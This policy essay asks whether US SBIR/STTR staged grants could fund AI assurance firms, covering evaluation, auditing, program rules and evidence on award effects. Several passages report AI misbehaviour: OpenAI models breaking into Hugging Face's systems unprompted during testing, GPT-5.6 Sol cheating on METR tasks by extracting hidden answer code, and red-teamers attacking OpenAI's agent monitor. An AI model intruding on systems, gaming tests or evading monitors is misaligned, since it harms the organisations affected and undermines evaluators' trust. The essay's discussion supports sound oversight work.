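# Staged Small-Business Innovation Grants as a Model for Funding AI Assurance Startups

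## What AI assurance firms do and why they might need public money

AI assurance means checking, by evaluation, audit or security testing, whether an AI system or the company that developed it meets stated claims or requirements. A hospital might want an outsider to confirm that a program for reading scans works as well on women as on men. A government might want to know whether a new model can help someone write malware before the model is released. Large developers run many such checks themselves. An assurance firm is a separate company that sells the checks or the tools for running them.

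Until recently, few people outside the industry had heard of AI assurance. Then in July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that they did so on their own during safety testing. In September, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Such evaluators are in short supply. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley and one of the most prominent evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

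Two US programs, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), already fund early work at small technology firms. STTR requires the firm to work with a research institution. Both programs give a small first award for testing an idea and a larger second award to firms that pass a review. The firm must then find a customer. Could the same design grow an independent market of firms that evaluate, audit and secure AI systems?

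### What the firms sell

Evaluation is the most familiar product. The evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and studies the responses to learn what the model can do or to find bad behaviour. In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark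 scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Businesses and governments do this work too. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, builds industry-specific benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI, a private company, announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two would develop tests together, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered.

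*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of the most capable AI systems as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep access to information that the public does not have. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a claim by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR rejected Anthropic's argument, which relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had arrived since the model's release. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated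 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Audits of more ordinary systems look more like product testing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the example of BSI, the British standards body. BSI examines a customer's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended, and follows an international standard when it measures bias.

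In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, the tester acts as an attacker. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. Large consultancies have also entered the field. CNBC reported that Anthropic will embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards.

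Security products work continuously while the customer's system is running. Robust Intelligence, a start-up that Cisco bought in 2024, sold an "AI Firewall" that screens the inputs and outputs of a customer's model for attacks and leaks of confidential data.

### Tools and judgements

An audit opinion is a judgement, and its value depends on the auditors' skill and independence and on how much the developer let them see. A firewall or a benchmark, by contrast, is a tool that the customer runs, and it works or fails regardless of who wrote it.

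The four outside assessors OpenAI named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026, include Goodfire, which supplies software, and Apollo Research, which supplies an opinion. Goodfire will use its platform for analysing the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo will have a team of six spend four months assessing four claims, according to terms quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo will then publish its conclusions, including a list of the questions it could not assess.

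Research grants suit firms that build software tools. Such a firm faces a technical question that a prototype can partly answer, and once the software exists, each additional customer costs little to serve. A grant is less obviously useful to a firm that sells judgements. That firm needs experienced people, a reputation and developers willing to give it access to their files, and each new client takes nearly as many hours as the last. SBIR awards also go only to for-profit businesses, which excludes METR and the many other non-profit evaluators.

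The line is less clear than this suggests, because making judgements requires tools. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market to do this responsibly, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the work of writing the tests.

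Auditors lack methods as well as materials. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from the best current practice at the lowest to a level at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally, and ask governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for the research needed to reach them. A grant for that research would fund tools, but customers who buy auditors' judgements would benefit from it.

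### The economic case for a subsidy

Governments subsidise young technology firms largely because others benefit from the firms' research without paying for it. Economists call these benefits spillovers. If a firm works out how to catch a model cheating on its tests, rivals and developers can copy the technique for free once it becomes known. The firm pays the whole cost of the research but collects only part of the benefit, so it will do less of this research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Spillovers are unusually large in assurance because a warning about a dangerous model protects people who never paid for the check.

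Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may be training on it. A firm can slow this decline by keeping its test questions secret, but then others learn little from them. A public funder that requires firms to publish their questions may lose some of the value of the benchmarks it paid for.

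Buyers struggle to tell a good check from a poor one. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, the same test runs produced estimates of 11 hours or more than 270, depending on a decision about cheating that most customers would not know to ask about. METR published all the figures, but a careless evaluator could have published only one. Buyers who cannot see quality will not pay extra for it, so careful firms, which have higher costs, lose business to cheaper ones. The UK government valued its national assurance market at just over £1 billion in 2024 but described the quality of what that market sells as unclear. It cited a finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

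Accreditation and professional standards address that problem more directly than research grants do. The UK government chose to start with them, through a code of ethics and a skills framework, alongside an £11 million innovation fund. A grant helps buyers only if it leads to better ways of measuring, or if winning it is itself a credible sign of quality.

The remaining argument for public money is that private investors may struggle to judge assurance firms. Venture capital is money invested in young firms in return for a share of ownership. Its investors expect many of these firms to fail and rely on a few large successes to cover the losses, so they have to choose carefully, but the founder of a firm with an unproven method knows more about it than they do. In assurance, confidentiality widens this gap. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*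 (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. An investor who wanted to judge an assurance firm by work of this kind would have to do so without the redacted evidence. A small public award could pay for a demonstration that outsiders are free to inspect.

Some investors do fund AI assurance firms. Vals AI, for example, announced a $40 million round in August 2026. The information gap probably matters most for a firm with a new method and no customers yet.

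Even if all three arguments hold, a grant achieves nothing when it pays for work that would have happened anyway. Additionality is the extent to which a grant causes work that would not otherwise have taken place. Its opposite is crowding out, in which public money replaces private money. For example, a start-up might plan to spend $200,000 on a monitoring tool and then win a $150,000 grant. If its total spending rises to $350,000, the grant is fully additional. If spending stays at $200,000 because investors put in $150,000 less, crowding out is complete. If spending rises to $275,000, half the grant is additional. An evaluation of the program has to estimate what the firm would have spent without the grant, because the firm's accounts show only what it actually spent.

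Subsidies can also crowd out private activity through competition for staff. British assurance providers told the government that they have difficulty finding employees with the full range of skills. If a subsidised firm hires its evaluators away from an unsubsidised one, the public money has moved those evaluators between firms without adding to their number.

### The case that money is not what is missing

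There may be few assurance firms because few customers want to pay for them and developers decide how much outsiders can see. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model when they used to get weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a usage cap they hit quickly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems and the expense of benchmarks to the fact that developers grant access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side". A firm with a grant would face the same access limits. OpenAI's chief executive had offered outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot program much more restrictive.

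The other half of the objection is that start-ups need customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". A research grant doesn't provide one, because it pays for building the product and ends before the sale. A start-up that wants to sell risk assessments to the big developers also has to compete with METR, which accepts no compensation for its own. Laws that require audits would create paying customers, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes California's first steps toward such laws.

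This view has some historical support. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a steam boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies that now certify cars and medical devices. According to the paper, a qualified technician could have spotted the fault beforehand, but regular inspections were not yet customary. The entrepreneurs, worried about their own boilers, introduced them without any research program.

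Unlike the technician in this comparison, nobody can yet inspect an AI model with that kind of confidence. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as the systems grow more complex. A law requiring every developer to hire an auditor would not solve this problem.

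Access is partly a technical problem. Developers worry about leaks, and Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as letting a few members of the audit team read certain documents on site, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A grant can pay to develop such summarising tools. They would help with developers who limit access because they fear leaks, but would do little about those who simply don't want outside auditors.

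## How SBIR and STTR take a firm from a first award to a sale

Congress created SBIR in 1982 and added STTR ten years later. The law funds both programs by making federal agencies reserve for small firms part of what they spend on research by outsiders, such as universities and contractors. Agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on such research must reserve 3.2% for SBIR, and those that spend more than $1 billion must reserve another 0.45% for STTR. Eleven agencies run an SBIR program and six of them also run STTR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The Small Business Administration (SBA) writes the common rules, but each agency picks its own topics and winners.

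Agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards and $662 million to STTR awards in fiscal year 2022. The combined total for 2024 was lower, at $4.4 billion, according to *Small Business Research Programs*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A November 2026 GAO report with the same main title counts more than 6,400 awards in 2024, which makes the average a little under $700,000. The law reserves no share of this money for AI assurance, so a firm in that field has to find an agency whose research needs it can meet.

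### From a topic to a first award

Suppose a start-up with six employees wants to build software that detects when an AI model has cheated on a test. It first needs a topic to apply under. In a specified topic, the agency describes the problem it wants solved. In an open topic, the agency names a broad area and firms propose whatever they think the agency could use. The money for 2024 was split almost equally between the two. The start-up could apply under a suitable open topic straight away, but it could use a specified topic only if an official had already decided that the agency needed better tests of AI.

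The National Science Foundation (NSF) does not use SBIR to buy technology for itself. Its May 2026 call for proposals sets out the steps for applicants, but it favours scientific instruments, so the start-up might fit better in NSF's general SBIR program, which continues alongside. NSF (2026) requires a firm to begin by sending a "Project Pitch" to the program's staff. The firm may submit a full proposal only if invited, and the invitation covers the next two deadlines. A firm may send two pitches in twelve months. The project's leader must do at least 51% of their work for the firm, which rules out a full-time professor who consults for it on the side.

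An NSF program officer and, in most cases, three or more outside experts read each proposal. They judge its contribution to knowledge, its benefit to society and its commercial prospects. SBA's *Policy Directives* require every agency to consider technical merit and commercial potential, and forbid them to use venture capital investment as a criterion. An agency may fund several rival solutions to the same problem.

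Proposals compete for a fixed budget, so a sound one can still lose. The weakest winner and the strongest loser may be nearly identical, and economists have used this similarity to measure how an award affects a firm. NSF expects to make about 70 first awards a year under its May call and about 12 second awards, or roughly one for every six first awards. These figures don't give success rates, because NSF does not forecast how many firms will apply for either award.

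SBA policy generally calls for agencies to notify winners within 90 days and to issue the award within 180. An earlier GAO review found that 20 of 29 agencies and defense components did not consistently issue awards on time, and that 11 of them issued at least half their awards late in 2020. A six-month wait for a decision is harder for a start-up with no revenue than for a consultancy.

The first award, which the programs call Phase I, generally lasts six to twelve months. Its standard ceiling is $323,090, according to Mondaq's *Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) 101*, a legal guide from May 2026. The SBA adjusts the ceilings for inflation, so slightly older sources list about $305,000 for a first award and $2 million for a second. Agencies may set lower limits or ask the SBA for permission to exceed the standard ones. NASA raised its limits by half in April 2026 (Military & Aerospace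 Electronics, *NASA shifts SBIR/STTR to BAA model with higher funding caps*, 2026), but they are still well below the standard ceilings.

| | First award | Second award |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ceiling, 2026 | $323,090 | $2,153,927 |
| NSF, May 2026 call | $305,000 | $1,250,000 |
| NASA, from April 2026 | $225,000 | $1,275,000 |

With a first award, the start-up might run its software on a few hundred recorded test sessions in which people already know which models cheated, and report how many cases it caught. That experiment is cheap, but some of the most valuable tests of dangerous capabilities are too expensive even to try out at this stage. At the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted for unpublished software flaws, the largest standard first award would buy three to six of them and leave almost nothing for staff.

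### The gate and the second award

A firm must pass a review to get the next stage of money. Every firm with a first award may apply for a second, and the agency may not limit applications to firms it invites. Reviewers consider the results of the first award, the technical merit of the new proposal and its commercial potential. A firm can demonstrate commercial potential with past sales, a commitment of private money or a customer's commitment to buy. Investors therefore have some influence, even though an agency may not make venture backing a criterion for the award. An assurance firm whose likely customers are a handful of AI developers may need a letter from one of them to show commercial potential.

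NSF accepts applications for second awards between 6 and 24 months after the first award begins. A firm that waits for its final results before applying may have months without income from either award. NSF's Fast-Track option shortens the gap by covering both stages in one application, with up to $400,000 for the first and $1,155,000 for the second.

Some firms can skip the first award. The SBA's rules have allowed the Department of Defense, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Education to give a second award to a firm that has shown its idea is feasible by other means. Granted AI, a vendor that tracks grant competitions, reports that seven of the thirteen Air Force SBIR topics in a release that opened in October 2026 work this way, at $2 million each. This route would suit an assurance company that has a working product and wants to adapt it for the military.

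The second award, or Phase II, typically lasts 24 months and pays for turning the idea into a working prototype or product. A firm may receive one further Phase II award to continue the same work. Agencies can also add supplements; NSF, for example, offers $50,000 to $500,000 to firms that bring in matching money from investors or customers.

If the agency met the 180-day target both times, the start-up would take three and a half to four years to go from its first full proposal to the end of its second award. A firm that applied in January 2027 would finish around the end of 2030, and its software would have to work on models that did not exist when reviewers read the proposal. That favours general methods, such as ways of spotting cheating in any test, over a fixed set of questions that developers may have mastered by then.

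### Phase III and the right to buy without a new competition

Phase III covers commercial sales of the technology, government purchases and further research, as long as the money comes from outside the two programs. The programs set no limit on its size or length, and the firm no longer has to qualify as a small business.

For a firm that wants government customers, the most valuable part of the system is a rule that lets agencies buy the technology resulting from its awards without holding another competition. Federal agencies normally have to hold a competition before they award a contract, but the SBA's rules count the competition for the first or second award as meeting that requirement. This right doesn't expire, and a firm can use it even if it never won a second award. An agency that wants the technology must try in good faith to buy it from the firm that developed it. If the agency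 plans to buy elsewhere, it has to notify the SBA, which can appeal the decision.

The start-up would therefore not have to compete against a larger contractor to sell its cheating detector to a federal agency that tests AI models. The rule would not help it sell to OpenAI or Anthropic, which can already buy from any company they like.

Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern, who took part in the National Academies' reviews of the programs, argue in Issues in Science and Technology that the hardest point often comes after Phase II, when the firm must find a customer, an investor or a larger system that can use its technology. The government does not know how many firms succeed. Firms must report sales from past awards to an SBA database, but GAO found in its September report that they had filed the required data for less than half of those awards. SBA officials said that even complete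 filings would need to be checked against other sources, such as tax records, to be reliable enough. A funder who copied this design for AI assurance would therefore have no reliable figure for how often it leads to a sale.

### Ownership, data rights and secret test questions

NSF takes no shares in the firms it funds, and the firms keep full ownership of their intellectual property. The government gets a limited licence to use the data and software that a firm produces with the award. For at least twenty years it may use and modify them internally, but it needs the firm's permission to disclose them for commercial or manufacturing purposes or to use them to help a competitor bid for a contract. After that, it may use them for its own purposes, and let others do so on its behalf, without paying royalties.

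These rules require the government to keep benchmark questions confidential for longer than any AI benchmark is likely to be useful, which suits firms whose benchmarks depend on secrecy. But that secrecy also weakens the argument that these firms should be subsidized because others benefit from their work.

The protection has gaps. The firm has to mark its data properly, because the government receives unlimited rights in anything unmarked, including the right to publish it. Officials may also share protected technical data with support contractors, outside evaluators and foreign governments that sign a non-disclosure agreement. A benchmark firm would want to know who receives its data, since a single leak to a developer could spoil the test.

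### Who may apply

An applicant must be a for-profit business with no more than 500 employees. The count includes employees of its affiliates, which are companies that control the applicant, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. This rule excludes some well-known AI assurance firms, such as Robust Intelligence, which belongs to Cisco, and Faculty, which belongs to Accenture.

US citizens or permanent residents, or other small firms that qualify, must own and control more than half of the business. SBIR has an exception for firms in which several venture capital, hedge or private equity funds together hold a majority. OpenGrants' *What are SBIR and STTR grants?* explains that no single fund may own more than 50% and that each agency decides whether to accept such firms. Agencies that accept them may spend at most 15% or 25% of their SBIR money on them, depending on the agency. STTR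 has no such exception. A young assurance firm whose founders still hold most of the shares can apply to any agency, but after several large funding rounds, some agencies may no longer accept it. Agencies apply these tests on the day they make the award, so a funding round that closes while a proposal is under review can make the firm ineligible.

### STTR and the non-profit evaluators

Non-profit evaluators such as METR cannot apply to either program. A for-profit subsidiary would also be ineligible if the non-profit held most of its shares, because a non-profit is neither a US citizen nor a qualifying small business. A company founded and owned by former staff could apply.

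STTR lets non-profits take part as a small firm's research partner. The firm must do at least 40% of the work and the research institution at least 30%, according to GovDash, a vendor that publishes guides to federal funding. The two can divide the remaining 30% as they like, and they must agree in writing who will own the resulting intellectual property before they receive any money. The SBA counts universities, hospitals and federally funded research centres as research institutions. It also counts any US non-profit that exists exclusively for scientific or educational purposes, so METR would plausibly qualify.

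If the money were split in proportion to the work, a non-profit partner would receive between $97,000 and $194,000 of a first award at the standard ceiling, and between $646,000 and $1.3 million of a second. SBIR also allows a firm to hire a non-profit as a subcontractor, but the firm must do at least two-thirds of the work in Phase I and at least half in Phase II.

Under both SBIR and STTR, the firm submits the proposal and holds the award. A non-profit that wanted to study hidden reasoning in AI models would first have to find a start-up that hoped to sell a product based on the findings. STTR is also small at NSF, which expects to make only 11 or 12 first awards and two second awards a year under its May call. Six agencies have an STTR program, but the Department of Commerce is not one of them. Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the federal government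 that works most closely with AI evaluators. It can fund a start-up through SBIR, but it cannot use STTR to bring in a non-profit such as METR as a partner.

### The lapse of 2025–26

The programs exist only as long as Congress renews them. Their authorization ran out on 30 September 2025, and Congress left them out of the temporary funding that reopened the government after that autumn's shutdown, according to Licitra in *New Report Recommends Congress Reinstate Key Small Business and Innovation Programs*. Agencies stopped making new awards. The lapse froze billions of dollars while Congress argued about reforms, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). President Trump ended the lapse on 13 April 2026 by signing Public Law 119-83, which renews both programs until 30 September 2031.

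Agencies may spend money left over from fiscal 2026 in fiscal 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), so much of the money was delayed rather than lost. The carryover does little to help a firm that finished its first award in October 2025 and had to pay its engineers through the winter. This is why Cohen, Feldman and Stern want Congress to make the programs permanent. A staged grant depends on the second stage being available when the firm reaches it, and the lapse showed that a firm can do everything right and still find no second award on offer.

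### Strategic breakthrough awards

The largest addition in the new law is a "strategic breakthrough" award of up to $30 million over as long as 48 months, almost fourteen times the standard ceiling for a Phase II award. The *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) limits these awards to firms that have already won at least one Phase II award. The firm must show through market research that its technology is an effective solution. It must also match the award in full with money from private investors or from government sources outside the first two phases. Money it had already raised does not count, because the matching funds must come as a result of the award. The agency must complete the contract within 90 days of receiving the proposal.

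At the Department of Defense, a senior purchasing official must also have committed to putting the product into the department's long-term budget plan, and at least a fifth of the matching money must be new defense funding. This makes the defense version close to an advance on a purchase.

Only agencies that must spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR may make breakthrough awards. They may spend up to 0.5% of their outside research budgets on these awards, and the money comes out of the 3.2% of those budgets already set aside for SBIR. (The Congressional Research Service's summary gives the limit as 0.5% of SBIR funds, which would be far smaller.) An agency that used the full allowance would put nearly a sixth of its minimum SBIR budget into a few very large awards, leaving less for first and second awards. This could do more harm than good in a field like AI assurance, where most firms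 are new.

An assurance firm could still make a case for a breakthrough award. Agencies may consider, among other factors, whether a federal customer intends to buy the technology and whether private investors have put too little money into the field. Time is short, however, because the authority for breakthrough awards ends in September 2031, and a start-up that applied for its first award in January 2027 would be unlikely to hold a Phase II award before the second half of 2028.

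### Proposal limits and security screening

From fiscal 2027, each agency must limit how many proposals a firm can submit per year, call or topic. An agency can waive the limit for urgent topics, for up to 5% of its topics in a year. *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the limits to concern that a few firms crowd out newcomers by submitting so many proposals. A new assurance firm with one idea should gain slightly from the change. The defense department now accepts only one proposal per topic from each firm, according to Granted AI. The SBA has separately proposed requiring firms with more than 25 recent second awards to earn a minimum share of their revenue from other sources, as Coughter reported for SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy.

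The law also tightens security checks. Agencies already had to look at a firm's cybersecurity, patents, employees and foreign ownership. They must now refuse any firm whose security risk involves a tie to an entity on one of eight federal lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies. They must also refuse a firm if the main evidence of a risk is classified, or if they decide that any other risk warrants refusal. The agency explains a refusal only as far as it considers appropriate, and the firm may apply again in a later round.

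Agencies were screening proposals on a large scale before the new rules. In its November report, GAO found that five agencies had checked more than 28,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and 2025. They identified over 1,700 possible foreign risks and over 11,000 others, such as weak cybersecurity. The possible foreign risks included a researcher who was also a professor in China and a company that had not disclosed a foreign business. An agency that flags a risk can still make the award with conditions attached. Many AI researchers trained or worked abroad, so assurance firms should expect questions about their staff as well as their investors.

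## What a first award does to a firm's chance of venture funding

Firms that win SBIR awards raise venture capital more often than firms that apply and lose. This is weak evidence that the award itself helps, because reviewers try to pick promising firms, and promising firms attract investors anyway. To measure the award's effect, researchers have to compare winners with losing firms that were equally promising at the time of the decision.

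Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, found such losing applicants in the files of the US Department of Energy. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), she estimated that a first award roughly doubles a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. The department keeps the names of losing applicants and officials' rankings of them secret, and Howell saw both only because she worked there as an unpaid employee. Much of the detail below comes from her earlier working paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), which differs from the published article in places.

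### Secret rankings and an unknown cutoff

Each year the department's technology offices write a set of narrow competitions, such as "Solar Powered Water Desalination". Three outside experts review each application for its scientific approach, the firm's ability to do the work at reasonable cost, and its commercial impact. A program official ranks the applicants using the reviews and their own judgement, then sends the list to a separate SBIR office, which decides how many firms to fund and selects them in rank order.

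The official ranks the firms without knowing how many will win. That number depends on budgets, the department's other commitments and how many fundable applications arrive across all the competitions. A competition may have one winner or four, and the average is 1.7 winners from about ten applicants.

Economists can estimate an award's effect by comparing applicants ranked just above and just below the cutoff for winning, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose an official thinks two solar firms are about equally good and ranks them second and third. If the SBIR office funds two firms, only the second-ranked of this pair gets money. Neither the firms nor the official could have arranged for the cutoff to fall there, so if the second-ranked firm goes on to do better, the award is the likely reason. One pair of firms could differ by luck, but the average across hundreds of pairs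 is reliable.

Howell used rankings from 1995 to 2013 in two DOE offices, one for energy efficiency and renewable energy and the other for fossil energy. *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* (Brown and Howell, 2018), a talk that summarised the published paper, lists 5,021 applications in 428 competitions. The 2014 version lists 5,671 ranked applications in 863 competitions, but its main regression on the full range of ranks also uses 5,021, so the two versions' headline estimates rest on much the same data. Howell excluded firms that had already won an award from either office. Half the applicants were no more than six years old, and 71% applied only once.

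### The estimating equation

The number of winners varies, so Howell renumbered the ranks around each cutoff. The lowest-ranked winner in a competition gets 1 and the highest-ranked loser gets −1. She then estimated this equation:

$$Y^{post}_{ic} = \alpha + \tau\,\mathbf{1}[R_{ic}>0] + f(R_{ic}) + \beta_1 Y^{prev}_{ic} + \beta_2 X_{ic} + \delta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

Here *i* stands for a firm and *c* for a competition. *Y*-post equals 1 if the firm raised venture capital at any time after the decision and 0 if it didn't. The bracketed term equals 1 for winners and 0 for losers, so the number in front of it, τ (tau), is the effect of the award. The function *f* of the rank *R* allows for the fact that better-ranked firms may do better whether or not they win.

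The remaining terms account for other differences between firms. *Y*-prev records whether the firm had raised venture capital before it applied, and *X* covers its other characteristics, mainly how many SBIR awards it had won elsewhere. The term δ (delta) gives each competition its own baseline, so Howell compares a solar firm from 2010 with its rivals in that competition, not with a coal firm from 1996. The constant α is the same starting point for every firm, and ε is everything the equation leaves out.

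She also had to choose how far from the cutoff to look. Firms within one place of it are the most alike, but there are only 1,872 of them, compared with 2,836 within two places. Researchers often apply this method to exam marks, where a passing student may be half a mark ahead of a failing one. With ten applicants, one place is a much bigger step, and the firms just below the line are usually second or third out of ten. The method therefore depends on good evidence that one place makes little difference to a firm's prospects.

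### Were the firms near the cutoff alike?

Howell compared firms just above and just below the award cutoff as they were before the decision. According to her online appendix to *Financing Innovation*, 9.1% of the winners had already raised venture capital, compared with 8.4% of the losers. On average, the winners were 9.4 years old and had 15.2 previous SBIR awards, while the losers were 10.4 years old and had 14.2. A few firms with many awards raise both award averages. She tested ten such characteristics, and every difference was small enough to be due to chance.

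She also checked whether the winners were working in more fashionable technologies. She took the field in which each firm patented most often and counted all later patents in that field, by anyone. The winners' fields produced slightly fewer than the losers'. In another test, she pretended that the cutoff fell one place higher, between two firms that had both won. She found no gap there, though one should have appeared if better-ranked firms simply did better.

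These checks cover only what Howell could observe. Officials knew things about the firms that aren't in any database, and they could have favoured the second-placed firm for good reasons. But to explain the result, those reasons would have to matter a great deal at the funding line and hardly at all one place above it.

### The size of the effect

In her preferred estimate, a first award raises the chance of later venture funding by 9 percentage points, from about 10% to 19%. The National Academies' *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs*, a review of the department's awards, reports the same 9-point estimate from the 2017 article. The standard error in the 2014 version implies a 95% range of roughly 4 to 14 points. Other ways of handling rank gave estimates from about 7 to 14 points, and a more flexible version gave estimates as high as 23 in one narrow sample. These results are hard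 to reconcile with an effect of zero, but the exact size is uncertain.

Within a year of the decision, winners were 5.8 percentage points more likely than losers to have raised venture capital. The gap grew to 7.5 points after two years and 8.2 after four, so most of it appeared in the first year.

Of 750 winning firms in the 2014 data, 549 had raised no private finance of any kind. An effect of 9 percentage points means that the department had to make about eleven awards for each additional firm that attracted venture capital. At $150,000 each, the size of a first award by the end of the period, eleven awards cost about $1.7 million. Given the uncertainty in the estimated effect, the range is about $1.1 million to $3.7 million.

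Applying also takes staff time. Firms told Howell that an application could occupy one or two employees full time for two months. With roughly six applicants for every award, the applications for a single award could take one to two years of staff time in total, most of it at firms that get nothing.

### Patents, sales and survival

Venture funding is a useful early measure because investors risk their own money, but it isn't the purpose of the program. Howell also looked at patents, revenue, and whether firms stayed in business.

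Howell's estimates of an award's effect on patents are all positive but differ widely in size. In the 2014 version, she reported almost three times as many patents within three years, but the figure fell to about 1.6 times and became statistically weak when she dropped the controls for firms' histories. For the published article, she weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, and the National Academies reported that gain as at least 30%. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report to the department, put the increase in citation-weighted patents at about 250%. A few firms hold a very large share of the patents, so altering the statistical model can change the average considerably, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than any of these figures.

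To measure revenue, the 2014 version relied on contractors who searched the internet for signs that each firm had ever sold anything. The share of firms with such signs rose from 52% to 63%, but Howell could not tell whether a firm's first sale came before or after its award. The 2017 results are stronger. According to the National Academies, an award doubled a firm's chance of having revenue and raised revenue by 30% among firms that had some.

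The 2019 report matched applicants to Census Bureau records, which are a much better source than web searches. Firms that won a first award had about 19% more employees, 29% higher payroll, 15% more revenue and 11% higher average wages than they would have had without it.

The two versions of the study differ most on survival. In 2014, Howell estimated a gain of about 4 points, but the estimate was so imprecise that she concluded she could not measure an effect. The appendix to the published article shows gains of 11 to 15 points, based on a smaller number of firms near the cutoff. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her later summary of her research, lists survival among the benefits. Given the difference between the two versions, the effect on survival is less certain than the effect on venture funding.

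### Which firms gain most

If the award works by relieving a shortage of money, it should help most the firms that investors know least about. The 2014 estimates fit that pattern.

| Applicants | Gain in chance of venture funding, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Under 3 years old | 16.8 |
| 3 years or older | 9.2 |
| Under 10 years old | 13.6 |
| 10 years or older | 4.7 |
| Immature technologies, such as solar and wind | 18.1 |
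| Mature technologies, such as coal and gas | 7.2 |

An established firm has a record that investors can look up and often some income of its own, while a two-year-old firm has neither. Previous SBIR awards also matter. Brown and Howell report that the effects were much stronger for first-time winners and sometimes appeared only for them.

The technologies divide less neatly than the table suggests. Howell counted vehicles and engines as mature, yet firms in that group, which also includes batteries, gained 12 points. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* lists automotive technologies, hydropower, carbon capture and efficient buildings among the fields where the award was most useful, and reports no measurable effect for coal or natural gas. Some single-technology estimates rest on very few firms. The largest, a 56-point gain in geothermal energy, comes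 from 51 applications.

The effect reported in the published article was also larger for hardware firms than for software firms. This matters for AI assurance because many firms in the field write software. A hardware start-up has to buy parts and build something before it can show investors that its idea works, while two programmers can often produce a demonstration on their own computers.

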